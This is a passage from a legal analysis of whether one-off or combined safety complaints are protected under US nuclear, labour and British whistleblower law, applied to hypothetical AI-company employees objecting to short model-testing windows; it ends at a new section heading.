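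Siler found that Sprague had not met this standard. Sprague never claimed that ANR was breaking nuclear rules, ignoring safety procedures or taking unacceptable risks. He had called some other workers incompetent after one mistake, and he had asked for a document he had no right to. Siler observed that employees who had won earlier cases had typically alleged a "concrete and continuing" safety concern. He cited a worker who had written seven internal reports on specific safety problems. But Siler added that a "single act or inquiry may, of course, fall under the ERA's scope" if it has a closer connection to safety than Sprague's conduct had.

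The word "continuing" describes the hazard, though people who quote the phrase can easily take it to describe the complaint. A faulty valve is a continuing hazard even if an engineer mentions it only once. If Sprague had complained ten times about the late spraying on 19 March, his complaints would still have been about what Siler called an isolated incident. He would have described a continuing hazard if he had told Emanuel, even once, that the radiation workers regularly sprayed too late.

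The court was still hard on Sprague. A man with an abnormally high radiation reading who says that the people responsible for protecting him don't know their job is arguably describing a continuing danger. Siler also counted it against him that nobody had changed or questioned ANR's procedures because of his complaints. The complaints did lead someone to order extra scans of the radiation workers, but Siler gave this little weight because the scans revealed no hazard. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the reasonable-belief rule and with OSHA's example of the machinist.

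The court gave a second reason for its decision. Even if the Act protected Sprague's complaints, ANR had no motive to punish him for them, because the mistake was not ANR's and correcting it would have cost the company nothing.

Nichols and Sprague both brought their claims under the old statute, before Congress expressly protected employees who notify their employer of an alleged violation. Siler believed the new text would have made no difference because it mostly codified earlier court decisions. That is probably right for Sprague, who alleged no violation, but an employee who reports a violation of a nuclear safety rule can now rely on paragraph (A).

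### Bravo or Charlie

David Sanders managed maintenance contractors at Energy Northwest's nuclear plant in Richland, Washington. Employees there write a "condition report" when they think someone may have violated a safety procedure, and a group of managers rates its severity as Alpha (the most serious), Bravo, Charlie or Delta. A Bravo report requires a root cause analysis, while a Charlie report goes through a simpler process.

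In October 2010, Sanders learned that several contractors in his department had finished their jobs without returning their access badges on time. The managers rated the report Bravo. Sanders and the head of security, Bruce Pease, then argued over whose department should fix the problem, and management chose Sanders's. About two weeks later, the security department received a report about one dismissed employee who had also kept his badge too long. The managers first rated it Bravo as well, but Pease argued for Charlie at the morning meeting, and they agreed.

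Sanders objected. Management told the two men to settle the matter between themselves, but they couldn't. The next day Sanders told the plant manager that he considered this a lower standard than the plant expected, and ended by saying, "I'll let it go as a Charlie, but I'm not in agreement".

Energy Northwest dismissed Sanders in April 2011, after nineteen years. It said he had improperly approved about $7,000 in travel and daily expenses for a contract worker who was the father of his daughter's child. Sanders claimed the real reasons were his objection to the Charlie rating and a change he had proposed to the badging procedure.

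The district court ruled for the company without a trial, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed. The district judge thought that Sanders's objection did not implicate safety definitively and specifically, because the managers had disagreed about the "priority and depth" of the solution and nobody had disputed that the company would deal with the badge. He did not rely on how often Sanders had objected.

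In *David Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2016), Judges Leavy and Graber disagreed on appeal about whether the Act covers a dispute of this kind. Leavy, writing for the majority, compared Sanders with Nichols and with an ironworker who had won in *Stone & Webster v. Herman*, and found that the other two had raised safety concerns they knew about first-hand. Sanders had neither discovered the badge problem nor written the report. The company already knew about the problem and was fixing it. Nothing in the evidence suggested that a Charlie report would go unremedied, or that management had hidden or neglected anything. The rating was a matter of opinion among colleagues, and Sanders had dropped his objection.

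Leavy concluded that "under these facts" Sanders's single expression of a difference of opinion lacked "a sufficient nexus to a concrete, ongoing safety concern". The word "single" contributes little to the reasoning behind that conclusion. Sanders had objected at a meeting, argued with Pease and complained to the plant manager the next day, so by any ordinary count he raised the issue more than once and with several people. His objection was "single" only in that he had one disagreement about one rating. If he had gone back to the plant manager three more times, Leavy could no longer have said that he let the matter go, but all of Leavy's other reasons would still apply.

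### The dissent

Judge Graber, dissenting in *David Sanders v. Energy Northwest*, thought the majority had added to the statute by requiring that management have overlooked the hazard and that the hazard be ongoing. The statute contains neither condition and protects "any other action" that carries out its purposes. She also pointed out that the Sixth Circuit, which the majority cited for its "concrete, ongoing" standard, had called such concerns typical of successful cases without requiring them, and had expressly accepted that a single act could qualify.

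*Bechtel* supports Graber on the other condition. Everyone at Turkey Point knew that the tools were radioactive, and the plant had a procedure for handling them. Nichols and Wright disagreed about whether the crew was handling a known risk carefully enough. Graber regarded Sanders's objection as the same kind of dispute. In her view, "insisting on a faster or more complete solution to a safety problem" plainly falls within the catch-all clause, even if the employer already knows about the problem.

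Graber also objected to how the majority had treated the facts. At this stage, before trial, judges must resolve doubtful facts in the employee's favour. Leavy quoted Sanders as letting the matter go, but Sanders had begun and ended his statement by saying he disagreed. Graber thought a jury could reasonably find that Sanders had stopped trying to change the outcome but still maintained that the plant was falling below its own standards.

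Graber has the better argument about the statute. A severity rating determines how thoroughly a company looks for the cause of a problem, and if the rating is too low, the cause may remain after the repair. Emphasizing that Sanders let the matter go is also unfair to an employee who follows the company's process. Management had told him to work out the disagreement with Pease, and when that failed, the decision was up to other managers. If he had kept objecting after they decided, the company could have accused him of insubordination.

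The majority's best point is that Sanders never explained what harm the Charlie rating would do. He compared it with the rating his own department had received and complained that the standards were inconsistent, shortly after a quarrel with the same colleague over responsibilities. Leavy could have based the decision on that omission alone, and employees would then have learned from the ruling that they should name the consequence they fear. Instead, it leaves them unsure whether they may criticise the handling of any problem management already knows about.

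Even if Sanders had won on protected activity, the company could have defended itself by proving that it would have dismissed him over the expenses anyway. The district judge called its evidence "compelling", while Graber thought that a jury might see the investigation as retaliation, partly because Pease had taken part in it. If his claim was weak, this defense could have defeated it, so the definition of protected activity did not need to screen it out.

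The disagreement matters for AI developers because they usually know the general risks of a model, such as misuse, before anyone objects. Their staff argue about how likely and how severe the misuse would be and how much testing it justifies, which are questions of priority and depth. The engineer who objects to a three-day testing window could lose under the majority's reasoning if the manager replies that the company knows about the risk and has a process for it. The nuclear statute doesn't cover her, but if Congress gave AI workers a similar catch-all clause, Ninth Circuit judges might well turn to *Sanders*, and the circuit includes California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

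### What later readers made of *Sanders*

Lawyers have drawn different rules from the case. In an update for employers, the law firm Proskauer presented the sentence about a "single expression" as the basis for the Ninth Circuit's ruling. The legal website Justia reduced the opinion to that sentence, although the court's own short description, on the same page, doesn't mention the number of objections. A summary from Willamette University's law school said the court ruled as it did because Sanders lacked independent knowledge and the company was aware of the problem. The law firm Pillsbury treated the decision as one more ruling that conduct needs a sufficient link to safety, and noted that in March 2016 the full court declined to rehear the case.

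An employer who read only the Proskauer or Justia summary might think it safe to dismiss someone who has objected once. Pillsbury's reading is closer to the opinion. Willamette's is accurate but incomplete. The two facts it highlights would not defeat every claim, since Nichols's employer also knew that its tools were contaminated.

In *Nelson v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2017), the Ninth Circuit turned a different part of the *Sanders* sentence into a general requirement. Richard Nelson's staffing company had hired the worker at the centre of the Sanders expenses dispute. Energy Northwest questioned Nelson in an investigation of expenses, and he argued that the Act protected his refusal to confirm its accusations of wrongdoing. The court wrote that protected conduct "must have" a sufficient nexus to a concrete, ongoing safety concern. In *Sanders*, it had said only that one man's conduct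 lacked such a nexus.

*Nelson* is weak authority for that requirement. The decision is unpublished, so it generally does not bind later courts, and the judges didn't need the word "ongoing" to reach their result. Nelson had never raised a safety issue during the investigation, so he would have lost under Graber's reading too. But if other judges adopted the word, it could leave employees who report past violations unprotected, such as one who discovers that her company skipped a required test last year, even if the same managers are likely to do it again.

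The Administrative Review Board had rejected a similar limit twenty years earlier, in *McCafferty v. Centerior Energy* (1996), according to the Department of Labor's digest. It ruled that a complaint may be protected even if the employer already knows about the hazard or has corrected it. The Board reasoned that employees would hesitate to report serious problems if they first had to find out whether someone else was dealing with them. But it accepted that an earlier correction could be relevant to the employer's motive, since a company has less reason to punish someone for reporting a problem it has already solved.

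### One-off complaints at the Labor Department

Most nuclear retaliation claims begin at the Department of Labor, whose decision-makers have often protected employees who spoke only once. In *Timmons v. Franklin Electric Coop* (1998), a case under the federal waste law, a worker objected aloud to his employer's plan to bury four oil barrels that he believed were leaking. The employer sent the barrels to a disposal company instead. It later argued that the law didn't protect the worker, because the barrels were never buried and he had not made a more formal complaint. The Board rejected both arguments.

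*Timmons* also shows a problem with protecting only sustained concerns. The worker had no reason to object again, because his employer listened the first time. A repetition requirement would leave the most effective objections unprotected, and an annoyed manager could punish an employee for a valid objection that was raised only once.

In *Talbert v. Washington Public Power Supply System* (1996), an employee at a meeting about emergency procedures at a nuclear plant asked a question that assumed one of the procedures was unsafe. The company wanted its engineers to follow the procedures strictly because the NRC was worried that the engineers treated them as guidelines. The company complained that the employee should have filed a form or spoken to management quietly, but the Board held that the Act protected his question. The Secretary had reached a similar result in *Crosier v. Portland General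 Electric* (1994), where an employee questioned his supervisor about a safety issue.

Even a refusal to answer can be protected. In *Hermanson v. Morrison Knudsen* (1996), an engineer asked a worker how much waste had spilled from a drum. The worker replied that he was under a gag order and would have to refer the engineer to management. The Board found this reply protected under the environmental statutes because it confirmed the spill and showed that someone needed to investigate further.

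A single report can also pass the "definitively and specifically" test. A nuclear worker named Kester told company officials that his supervisor had tried to blackmail him into taking the blame for falsified access clearances. He wanted to be able to speak honestly to an NRC investigator. In 2003 the Board held that this met the Sixth Circuit's standard, because Kester's department was the first line of defence against unauthorised people entering the plants. Sanders's objection also concerned access to a nuclear plant, so the subject doesn't explain why he lost and Kester won. Kester reported serious misconduct that could let unauthorised people in, while Sanders disputed how his colleagues had classified a late badge.

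The Board set out its general approach in *Williams v. Mason & Hanger* (2002), a case about workers who handled nuclear weapons. An employee may raise a concern orally or in writing. The concern must be specific enough to relate to a "practice, condition, directive or occurrence", and the employee must reasonably believe that compliance with nuclear safety standards is in question. The employee does not have to cite a regulation or prove a violation. An "occurrence" can be a single event, so this standard is more generous than the Ninth Circuit's reference to ongoing concerns.

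Two limits of these rulings could cause problems for AI safety staff. In *Erickson v. EPA* (2006), the Board explained that the environmental statutes do not protect a complaint based on a vague notion of harm or on many assumptions. The Secretary had applied this idea to software in *Crosby v. Hughes Aircraft* (1993), where an employee feared there would be a bug in a gas detector program that nobody had begun to write. The Secretary decided that too many speculative steps separated the bug from a violation of environmental law. Researchers who warn about a model that their company has not yet trained may face the same objection.

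*Hoffman v. NextEra Energy* (2013) resembles the dispute over the testing window more closely. After two reactors shut down automatically, the plant's general manager set a target of restarting them within 12 hours. Hoffman, the assistant operations manager, told a vice president this was too little time. When the vice president kept the target, Hoffman went home and later resigned by email. The Board refused to treat the resignation as protected. An unsafe restart was unlikely, since it would have needed many people's cooperation under outside oversight, and the company had already extended the target to 24 hours, as Hoffman would have learned if he had asked. Resigning is a much bigger step than telling a vice president that the schedule is too short, so the ruling is a poor guide to how the Board would treat an engineer who only objects.

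In the same case, the Board rejected eight other claims of protected activity because Hoffman's suggestions and inquiries did not specifically and definitively implicate nuclear safety. It described this test as the courts' reading of the catch-all clause. It acknowledged "some concern" about whether the test was proper but left the question for another case because Hoffman would have lost either way.

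An employee can't count on a federal court to follow the Labor Department's more generous rulings. In *Bechtel*, the Eleventh Circuit accepted the Secretary's view partly because the *Chevron* doctrine then required judges to adopt an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024. But the Eleventh Circuit also said that a broad reading of this kind of law would have been appropriate even without *Chevron*, and judges may still find the Department's reasoning persuasive.

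### A working test for one objection

None of these decisions sets out a complete test, but most are consistent with asking whether the employee described a specific hazard, identified something deficient in how the employer was handling it, raised this as a concern, and did so before the problem was resolved. The table applies these questions to five of the cases.

| Employee | Hazard | Deficiency | Resolved when he spoke? | How he raised it | Protected? |
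|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols | Radioactive contamination on tools | Measuring the tools in the wrong place | No | Told his foreman and the foreman's superior | Yes |
| Timmons | Leaking oil barrels | Plan to bury them | No | Objected aloud | Yes |
| Talbert | Unsafe response to an emergency | One of the plant's procedures | No | Asked a question at a meeting | Yes |
| Sprague | Radioactive particles in the air | One late spraying; no faulty procedure named | The incident was over | Called the radiation workers incompetent | No |
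| Sanders | Late return of an access badge | Severity rating too low; no consequence named | Repair under way | Told managers that he disagreed | No |

Repetition is useful evidence on several of these questions. Nichols's first question to Wright was ambiguous because a carpenter new to the radiation area might only want to know the procedure, and the administrative law judge understood it that way. After Nichols heard the answer and took the matter to Wright's superior, it was hard to believe that he was only asking for information. But he could have removed the ambiguity in his first conversation by saying that Wright's method would expose people to radiation. An employee who clearly states the danger has less need to repeat her objection to show that she meant it.

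The hazard and the deficiency have to be specific, but the employee can be unsure about the law. In a 1993 case under the water pollution statute, a Potomac Electric Power Company employee named Abu-Hjeli pointed out flaws in the data and statistics of studies that the company had prepared for possible use with state regulators. The company corrected the flaws. The Secretary ruled that Abu-Hjeli's reports were protected because he needed only a reasonable perception of a violation. An evaluator who reports that a safety test used a faulty sample is making a similar objection.

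An employee must voice a concern to be protected, because an employer can't retaliate over a belief it has never heard about. In the *Knox* litigation, an employee at a federal job training centre reasonably believed that asbestos was escaping into the outside air. He had complained about asbestos inside the buildings but never told managers that he feared it was getting outside. The Fourth Circuit therefore held in 2007 that this fear could not have been their reason for punishing him.

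Whether a problem counts as resolved should depend on what the employee could reasonably believe when she spoke. Otherwise, an employer could defeat any claim by pointing to a repair that nobody had told her about. Similarly, in *Phillips v. Stanley Smith Security* (2001), the Board held that the NRC's approval of a plant's security plan did not necessarily make a worker's concerns about it unreasonable.

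An employee who repeats a concern after the employer has dealt with it can lose protection, like the worker in OSHA's example who still refuses to work after an air test comes back clean. Williams, a Baltimore mathematics teacher, complained that several schools contained dangerous lead and asbestos. In 2005 the Fourth Circuit agreed that the environmental statutes protected her first complaints. But after the school system took important steps at each school, it was no longer reasonable for her to keep claiming that the buildings were unsafe, and her later complaints lost their protection. One judge dissented. In *Schlagel v. Dow Corning* (2004), the Board suggested that an employee who recirculated old emails after the company had investigated them might also lose protection.

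## When several communications are judged together

An employee who sees a problem rarely sets it all out in one message. The engineer with the three-day testing window might ask her manager on Monday how long the tests normally take, tell him on Wednesday that three days are too few to find dangerous behaviour, and warn her teammates on Thursday that nothing has changed. She mentions no danger on Monday, and the teammates she warns on Thursday can't move the release date. If a court judged each message separately, the company could admit that it dismissed her for Thursday's warning and argue that the law doesn't cover it. Courts in the United States and Britain have sometimes read such messages together, which British lawyers call aggregation.

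### Four days at Browns Ferry

The clearest American example is Judge Cudahy's 1997 opinion in *Stone & Webster Engineering Corporation v. Herman*, an Eleventh Circuit case about Browns Ferry, an Alabama nuclear plant where a fire had nearly caused a meltdown in 1975. Douglas Harrison was a lead foreman for the contractor Stone & Webster, which was rebuilding steel platforms in the drywell, the steel and concrete structure that encloses a reactor. Labourers stayed to watch for fires after welding and similar work until October 1992, when the company gave the ironworkers primary responsibility for this, with two roving labourers to help on each level.

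On Monday 1 February 1993, Harrison held the weekly safety meeting, and his ironworkers insisted that the new arrangement was unsafe. Their foremen told him afterwards that it also broke the fire rules of the plant's operator, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Harrison took the complaints to the TVA's fire marshal. He and the labourers' lead foreman then told Steven Ehele, Stone & Webster's drywell manager, that the marshal wanted to talk to him. Ehele replied that the two men were eating him alive on man-hours.

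On Tuesday, Harrison learned that nobody had solved the problem and that Ehele hadn't contacted the marshal. He went to the NRC's field office across the street and filed a complaint. At about two that afternoon, a supervisor told him he was now an ordinary foreman, at $2 an hour less.

On Wednesday, Harrison took a place as a rank-and-file ironworker so that he wouldn't displace another foreman. He also had his former crews called together and told them about his demotion and the unchanged fire watch. They refused to work until Ehele persuaded them to. That afternoon, the company and the union agreed to give the fire watch back to the labourers.

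On Thursday, Ehele had Harrison moved out of the drywell to less prestigious work, such as putting up chain-link fences. According to the steward who delivered the message, Ehele called Harrison a troublemaker and said that to the ironworkers he was like Moses at the Red Sea.

Cudahy easily found protected activity under the Act in the demotion claim, because Harrison had by then spoken to a plant fire official, his employer and the regulator. The transfer claim was harder because the Secretary of Labor and the administrative law judge agreed that the transfer resulted from Wednesday's meeting, and the Act doesn't mention talking to co-workers. The administrative law judge had recommended dismissing the case, but the Secretary ruled for Harrison.

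The Secretary wanted the court to declare that the Act protects what employees tell their co-workers, and Stone & Webster wanted it to declare the opposite. Cudahy left open whether the Act protects "an isolated or private communication". He asked the narrower question of whether an employer may single out and punish a public act closely related to safety complaints that the employee has already made in ways the Act plainly protects. He thought that allowing this would defeat the Act's purpose. Harrison's complaints were "mutually reinforcing", and at the meeting he repeated in public what he had already told the company and the TVA, which in practice gave the company one more notice of the problem.

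Cudahy had reasons for not going further. He knew of no earlier decision on speech to co-workers, and he stressed that the Act doesn't protect everything an employee does in the name of safety. He also accepted that a broad rule might protect people who stir up trouble over pay or staffing, as Stone & Webster accused Harrison of doing. Harrison's complaints on Monday and Tuesday made that accusation less plausible. He had just taken the same problem to a fire marshal and the NRC, so he was probably talking about fire safety when he raised it with his crew.

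The decision has two limits. It helps an employee whose series of communications already includes a protected act, so it doesn't show that several unprotected remarks can be protected when taken together. Cudahy also upheld the Secretary's reading as permissible under the *Chevron* doctrine, which courts no longer apply.

### Seven reports and a fifty-point list

The worker with seven internal reports whom Siler contrasted with Sprague was the claimant in *Pogue v. Department of Labor*, a case about the Navy's Mare Island shipyard. The Secretary decided the case in May 1990, and the Ninth Circuit later reversed that decision, but not its conclusion that the whistleblower clause of the federal hazardous-waste cleanup law bound the Navy, as the US Department of Labor (1994) noted in a later case. *Pogue* is weaker support for aggregation than the number of reports suggests, because each report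 could have qualified on its own if each described a specific safety problem, as Siler's account implies.

In another Ninth Circuit case, *Tamosaitis v. URS, Inc* (Berzon, 2014), an engineer raised many concerns within two days. The opinion takes the background from his complaint. Walter Tamosaitis worked for a URS company, a subcontractor to Bechtel on a plant that would turn nuclear waste at the Hanford site in Washington State into glass. He led a study that identified 28 technical issues, and 27 were closed on time. The last was how to mix the waste in some of the tanks. Tamosaitis wanted until September 2010 to solve it, but Bechtel stood to lose a $6 million fee if it was still open after June.

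When Bechtel announced that the issue would close on its schedule, Tamosaitis brought a list of fifty environmental and safety concerns to a Bechtel meeting. He forwarded the list to a URS manager and emailed several consultants, hoping they would oppose the closure and publicise his concerns. Two days later, URS removed him from the project and sent him to a basement office, where he supervised nobody.

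The Ninth Circuit didn't have to decide whether the list and the emails formed one protected act, because URS had conceded that Tamosaitis engaged in protected activity and suffered retaliation for it, and argued only that Bechtel was responsible. But the managers' emails are good evidence of how retaliation works. Bechtel's project director wrote that he was "livid about the string of emails Walt has sent in the last 2 days". He was angry about all of them, so it would be futile to ask which one led to Tamosaitis losing his job.

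A list like this also puts many concerns into a single communication. Under paragraph (A) of the ERA, one item that reports an alleged violation is enough to notify the employer, even if the other 49 are weaker.

### Three emails about snow

British law goes further than *Stone & Webster*, because it allows messages to qualify together even if none would qualify alone. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a disclosure of information if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it shows one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include danger to any individual's health or safety, so the worker need not allege that anyone has broken the law.

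The main authority on combining messages is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Norbrook Laboratories (GB) Ltd v Shaw* (2014). Shaw managed sales staff who drove to customers across the United Kingdom. After heavy snow fell, he asked the health and safety manager on 30 November 2010 what his team should do about driving in it, and whether the company had a policy or had assessed the risk. About 80 minutes later he wrote again, saying that the team was under a lot of pressure to stay on the roads "and it is dangerous". On 6 December he told the human resources department that he had a duty to care for his team's safety and knew from his own driving how dangerous the snow could be.

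The company dismissed Shaw before he had worked there long enough to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. He could still claim that he was dismissed for a protected disclosure, which requires no minimum service, so his case depended on the emails. The company's lawyer argued that nothing in the statute allowed a disclosure to consist of separate messages sent on different days to different people, but conceded that an earlier message could give context to a later one.

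Mrs Justice Slade ruled that an earlier message can be "embedded" in a later one, and that the two may then amount to a protected disclosure even if neither would alone. Whether they do is a question of fact. She also rejected the argument that Shaw had been too vague because he didn't say which drivers were in danger. The weather changed from day to day and place to place, so he didn't have to identify them. This was a preliminary ruling that the emails could qualify, and Shaw still had to prove why the company had dismissed him.

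Shaw may not have needed aggregation. The 12:04 email says who is in danger and why, and the Court of Appeal later described both it and the email to human resources as disclosing information about a risk. The 10:41 question adds that the subject is snow, which the 12:04 email doesn't mention.

### Thirty-seven messages about a trading desk

The Court of Appeal's 2020 decision in *Dray Simpson v Cantor Fitzgerald Europe*, by Lord Justice Bean, shows the limits of the British rule. Simpson sold bonds for an investment bank, which dismissed him in December 2015 after less than a year. He claimed to have made four protected disclosures, each spread over several conversations and messages, about misconduct by the traders he worked with. One accused them of front-running, which means buying a bond for the bank just before placing a client's large order that will push up the bond's price.

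The employment tribunal divided Simpson's account into 37 separately dated communications and found that none was protected. His lawyer called this "atomisation" and argued that the tribunal should have considered the communications as a whole. Bean agreed with Slade that messages can be read together and called the principle common sense. The principle didn't help Simpson, because the tribunal's findings ruled out every message, whether read alone or together with earlier ones.

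Simpson had sent colleagues news of fraud trials, which he later said was a subtle way of telling them their own practices were corrupt. He told a manager he was unsure that the desk's way of working was "most efficient". In another email he described a trade and added, "There's a name for that practice". He might have meant front-running, but the tribunal found that he was mainly complaining about lost commission.

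British courts require a disclosure to contain enough specific facts to be capable of showing the wrongdoing or danger. Messages read together can meet this test when one supplies a fact that another lacks, as Shaw's did. Simpson's hints contained no such facts, so more hints of the same kind would not have helped. *Simpson v Cantor Fitzgerald whistleblowing insiders separability and aggregation*, by barristers at Littleton Chambers, likewise treats aggregation as part of the question whether the worker disclosed enough information to support a reasonable belief.

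Context can also count against an employee. Simpson's repeated complaints about commission helped to persuade the tribunal that his more ambiguous messages were about money too. Shaw's team was also worried about pay, but his emails still counted as a disclosure because he had stated the danger plainly. The law firm DAC Beachcroft told employers that making a lot of allegations would not win protection, but advised them to assess the allegations as a whole. That is sensible advice, because a manager who checks each message separately may miss a real danger as well as a legal risk.

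### Which messages belong together

These decisions suggest answers to the questions most likely to arise about which messages form a series, but none gives a complete rule.

The messages should concern the same hazard or decision. Harrison always talked about the fire watch, and Shaw always talked about driving in snow. The engineer's question about testing time belongs with her later warning because it helps explain the warning. A complaint about building security in the same week doesn't, even though both are about safety in a general sense. A shared subject isn't enough if the messages don't raise a safety concern. Sanders had two disputes over late badges, but the US Department of Labor's digest records that neither implicated safety, and there was still no identified danger when the two were considered together.

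Messages sent to different people can be judged together. Slade accepted this for Shaw's emails to two departments because the one to human resources made it clear that he had raised the matter before. She thought the company's objection might have had some force if human resources could reasonably have been unaware of the earlier emails. An employee who writes to someone new can avoid this problem by forwarding or mentioning the earlier message.

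Talking to co-workers is riskier under the AI laws than under the ERA. *Stone & Webster* relied on the ERA's catch-all clause about carrying out the Act's purposes, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects a report to an ordinary teammate. An AI employee in Harrison's position would have to argue that her warning to the team also served as notice to her manager, as Cudahy found Harrison's had. The argument is stronger if the manager was in the meeting or the chat channel.

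The person who decides on the dismissal doesn't have to have seen every message. Stone & Webster didn't know about Harrison's complaint to the NRC when it demoted him, but it knew about his visits to the fire marshal and to Ehele, which was enough to establish knowledge. A message the employer didn't know about can't have influenced its decision, though it may help prove that the employee's concern was sincere.

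Sometimes the person who wants a whistleblower dismissed isn't the one who makes the decision. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti*, which Bean discussed, a line manager wanted to be rid of an employee because of her disclosures and pretended that her work was poor. Another manager believed him and dismissed her. The UK Supreme Court treated the line manager's hidden reason as the employer's reason. Simpson couldn't use this argument because the colleagues he blamed had played no part in the disciplinary decision.

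Berzon held that retaliation is a contributing factor when an employer punishes an employee to satisfy a customer that it knows is retaliating. Under a law with the same test, a firm that evaluates AI models couldn't defend dismissing an evaluator by saying that the developer had demanded it.

For causation, the date of the employer's decision matters more than the date it tells the employee. Five Stone & Webster managers testified that they had chosen Harrison for demotion before he said anything about fire. In late January, the drywell had nine foremen for 38 ironworkers, about twice the company's usual ratio, and by 30 January the managers had proposed three men for demotion. But the company didn't tell Harrison until the day after his first complaints, and on the day it told him, it spared the other two men. Judge Cudahy admitted that he might have believed the company if he had been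 deciding the case afresh. But he only had to decide whether substantial evidence supported the Secretary of Labor's finding, and he held that it did.

The employer has a complete defense if it can prove that it had firmly decided on the punishment before the employee first raised a concern. If it can't, a short interval between the latest message and the punishment is evidence of retaliation, as with Harrison's transfer the day after his meeting. An ERA claim isn't late just because the messages are old, since the filing period starts with the adverse action.

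If several messages qualify only in combination, the employee has made no protected disclosure until she sends the one that completes it. If Shaw's disclosure had been complete only with the email of 6 December, the company could have dismissed him on 3 December without breaking this law. This is a good reason for an employee to name the danger in her first message, and for courts not to demand too much of that message.

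British dismissal law gives employees another reason to combine messages, because the protected disclosure must be the only or principal reason for the dismissal. If a manager acts because of five complaints, perhaps none of them is the principal reason by itself. Bean acknowledged that aggregation might have been crucial if some of Simpson's communications had been the main reason for his dismissal, but the tribunal found that he was dismissed for his confrontational attitude, poor attendance and distrust of his colleagues. In the US, one protected message that contributed to the decision is enough under the ERA, so employees need aggregation mainly to show that a message was protected.

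Harrison's complaints spanned three days and Shaw's emails a week. 3PB's *Dray Simpson v Cantor Fitzgerald* (2019), a barristers' commentary on the earlier appeal in Simpson's case, reports that the appeal judge described a scale on which combining messages is most clearly appropriate when there are only two and the later one refers back to the earlier. Simpson's 37 communications over several months were far from that end of the scale.

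None of the judges set a maximum interval between communications, and a fixed limit would make little sense. An engineer who waits six weeks for test results that her manager promised, and then writes "as I warned in March", has connected the two messages herself. An unexplained silence is more damaging. The tribunal found it extraordinary that Simpson had gone a month without telling the bank's compliance staff about an allegedly blatant case of front-running, and treated this as a sign that he didn't believe his own allegation. That inference is fair against someone who claims to know of a crime and doesn't report it, but it would be unfair to an employee who reported a danger clearly and then waited for an answer.

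### Why aggregation is not a pattern requirement

Reading messages together has the opposite effect from requiring a sustained concern, although a judge looks at everything the employee said in both cases. Reading them together gives the employee a second way to qualify if no single message is enough. If a sustained concern is required, a message that would otherwise qualify fails when it is the only one.

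| What the employee did | Each message judged alone | Messages read together | Pattern required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave one specific warning | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Gave a specific warning and repeated it | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Asked a question, then supplied the missing facts in a later message | May fail | Protected | Protected if two messages are enough |
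| Dropped many vague hints | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected, unless the rule only counts messages |

In *Stone & Webster*, Cudahy didn't require a pattern of protected activity when he considered the complaints that came before the demotion. The pattern mattered only to the transfer, where he concluded that Harrison's talk to his co-workers fitted into "an extended pattern of otherwise protected activity". Without that pattern, the talk might not have qualified for protection. An employer might misread the quoted words to argue that the ERA protects only patterns.

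Counting messages also wouldn't identify the concerns that most deserve protection. If a rule required only repetition, Simpson would have met the threshold 37 times over, while the worker in *Timmons*, who objected once, would not have met it.

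## How other industries treat a single complaint

The nuclear decisions interpret one statute with an unusually vague catch-all clause, so legislators might not want to copy them. Other federal laws protect complaints by factory workers, truck drivers, railway staff, employees of listed companies and civil servants, and none sets a minimum number. They limit claims in other ways, such as by what the employee reported, whether the employee's belief was reasonable or who received the report. An earlier complaint matters mainly when a worker refuses to do the job.

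### One driver and one truck

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for their mutual aid or protection. The phrase suggests at least two people acting together. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether Section 7 could protect a Detroit garbage truck driver who acted alone.

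On Saturday 12 May 1979, a brake problem caused a colleague's truck, No. 244, to nearly hit James Brown's. Mechanics said they would repair the brakes over the weekend or on Monday morning. On Monday, Brown's own truck had a faulty wheel, and a supervisor told him to drive No. 244 instead. Brown refused, saying something was wrong with its brakes. A second supervisor replied that half the trucks had problems and that the company couldn't do business if it tried to fix them all. Brown refused again, and the company dismissed him later that day.

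The union contract barred the company from making employees drive unsafe vehicles and let employees refuse unless the refusal was unjustified. Brown didn't mention the contract to either supervisor, and the union later declined to pursue his grievance because it found the claim had no objective merit. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, still ruled that his refusal was concerted activity. Five of the nine justices accepted this as a reasonable interpretation.

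Justice Brennan reasoned that the drivers had won this right by bargaining together, and that when Brown invoked it, he was reminding the company of a promise it had made to all of them. Brown didn't have to cite the contract, as long as his supervisors could tell what he was complaining about. Workers often know little about labour law, and Brennan thought that requiring a reference to the contract would probably be "a trap for the unwary". Brennan also saw no clear line between a first protest and a formal grievance. The protest naturally comes first, and if the employer responds well, the worker may not need to file a grievance.

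The Court decided that Brown's refusal was concerted but left open whether the Act protected him. A worker can lose protection by invoking a right abusively or by breaking a contract term, such as a no-strike clause, that limits how he may invoke it. Purely personal griping isn't concerted activity.

Justice O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters, thought Brown had acted for himself. She warned that the NLRB's doctrine would turn ordinary contract disputes into unfair labour practice cases, although Congress had left the enforcement of contracts to the courts. Her objection concerns who should hear the dispute and would apply equally to a driver who had refused the truck ten times. The doctrine does reach well beyond safety. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the NLRB relied on *City Disposal* to protect a worker named Conway, whose employer had dismissed him after he insisted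 on the lunch break in his contract.

Brown's argument depended on a union contract, which an AI engineer usually doesn't have. In *Meyers Industries*, decided a few weeks before *City Disposal*, the NLRB ruled against a non-union driver who had also refused to drive with bad brakes. It held that one employee's complaint isn't concerted merely because other employees would presumably share it. According to another U.S. Department of Justice brief, an appeals court found that the NLRB had wrongly assumed the Act required such a narrow definition. In 1986 the NLRB chose to keep the definition, but accepted that it covers a lone employee who tries to start group action.

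Under the National Labor Relations Act, protection for non-union staff depends on whether more than one person takes part, not on how many complaints they make. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court protected seven non-union workers who walked out of a freezing machine shop, even though they had made no specific demand first. An engineer who objects alone to a three-day testing window might therefore be better protected if a colleague joined her than if she objected again by herself. They would still have to show that they were acting for employees' mutual aid or protection, which could be hard if the danger was to the public.

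### Refusing dangerous work

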